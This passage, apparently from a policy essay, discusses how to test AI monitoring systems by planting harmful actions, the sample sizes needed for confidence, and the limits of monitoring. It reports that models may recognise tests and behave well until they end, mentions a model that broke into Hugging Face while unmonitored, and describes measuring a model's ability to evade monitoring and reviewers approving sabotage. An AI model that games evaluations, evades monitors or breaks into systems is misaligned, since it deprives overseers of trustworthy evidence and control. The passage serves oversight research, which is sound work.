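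For example, testers could hide harmful actions among a model's ordinary work and count how many the monitoring system catches. The test needs a cap on false alarms, because a monitor could otherwise pass by flagging everything. If testers hide 60 harmful actions and the monitor catches them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of actions of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, they would need to hide about 3,000 actions and have the monitor catch them all. A regulator could write either maximum miss rate into a rule.

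This condition can fail for a model far below the best human performance, as when nobody can read a mediocre model's reasoning, and it can hold for one far above it, as with formal proofs. The relevant comparison is between the model and the system that monitors it, including the reviewers, the software and any other AI that helps them. OpenAI's new monitoring is part of such a system, and its 20% cost limits in practice how much monitoring a company will pay for.

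Monitoring tests cover only the harmful actions that testers think of, and a more capable model may act in ways that none of them would invent. It may also recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. 杨 reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them. A perfect score on planted actions is therefore weaker evidence for a strong model than for a weak one. As models improve, testers should rely more on other evidence, such as searches of real records for actions the monitor missed.

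Companies also have to use the monitoring they have. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because, by Pachocki's account, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. A rule about monitorability would not have helped unless it also required companies to monitor every model that might be capable of such an attack. Identifying those models requires another capability threshold. A functional threshold would suit this purpose better than one based on the best human performance, since a model can break into a company without being the world's best hacker.

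Monitoring also does little to prevent some other dangers. A thief who copies a model can run it without a monitor, and a government can misuse a model even while monitoring it well. Anthropic's latest delay was partly about theft. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its models' security and their alignment, meaning how well they act as their developers intend. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company's stated reasons for the delay concern the state of its safeguards and don't depend on whether the next model will outperform the best humans.

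oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to measure three things: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Testers can measure the second directly, with experiments like the one above. They can measure the third in months of ordinary progress per month. Only general capability needs some outside reference point to show what a score means, and that could be a list of dangerous tasks instead of a human champion.

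People's ability still matters when a monitor flags an AI's action, because someone has to decide whether the action is harmful. If reviewers can't follow an AI's change to a training program, they may approve sabotage or block a real improvement. A company can test its reviewers by giving them flagged changes whose effects it already knows and counting their mistakes. It should test the reviewers who will be on duty and give them the same amount of time they will have on the job.
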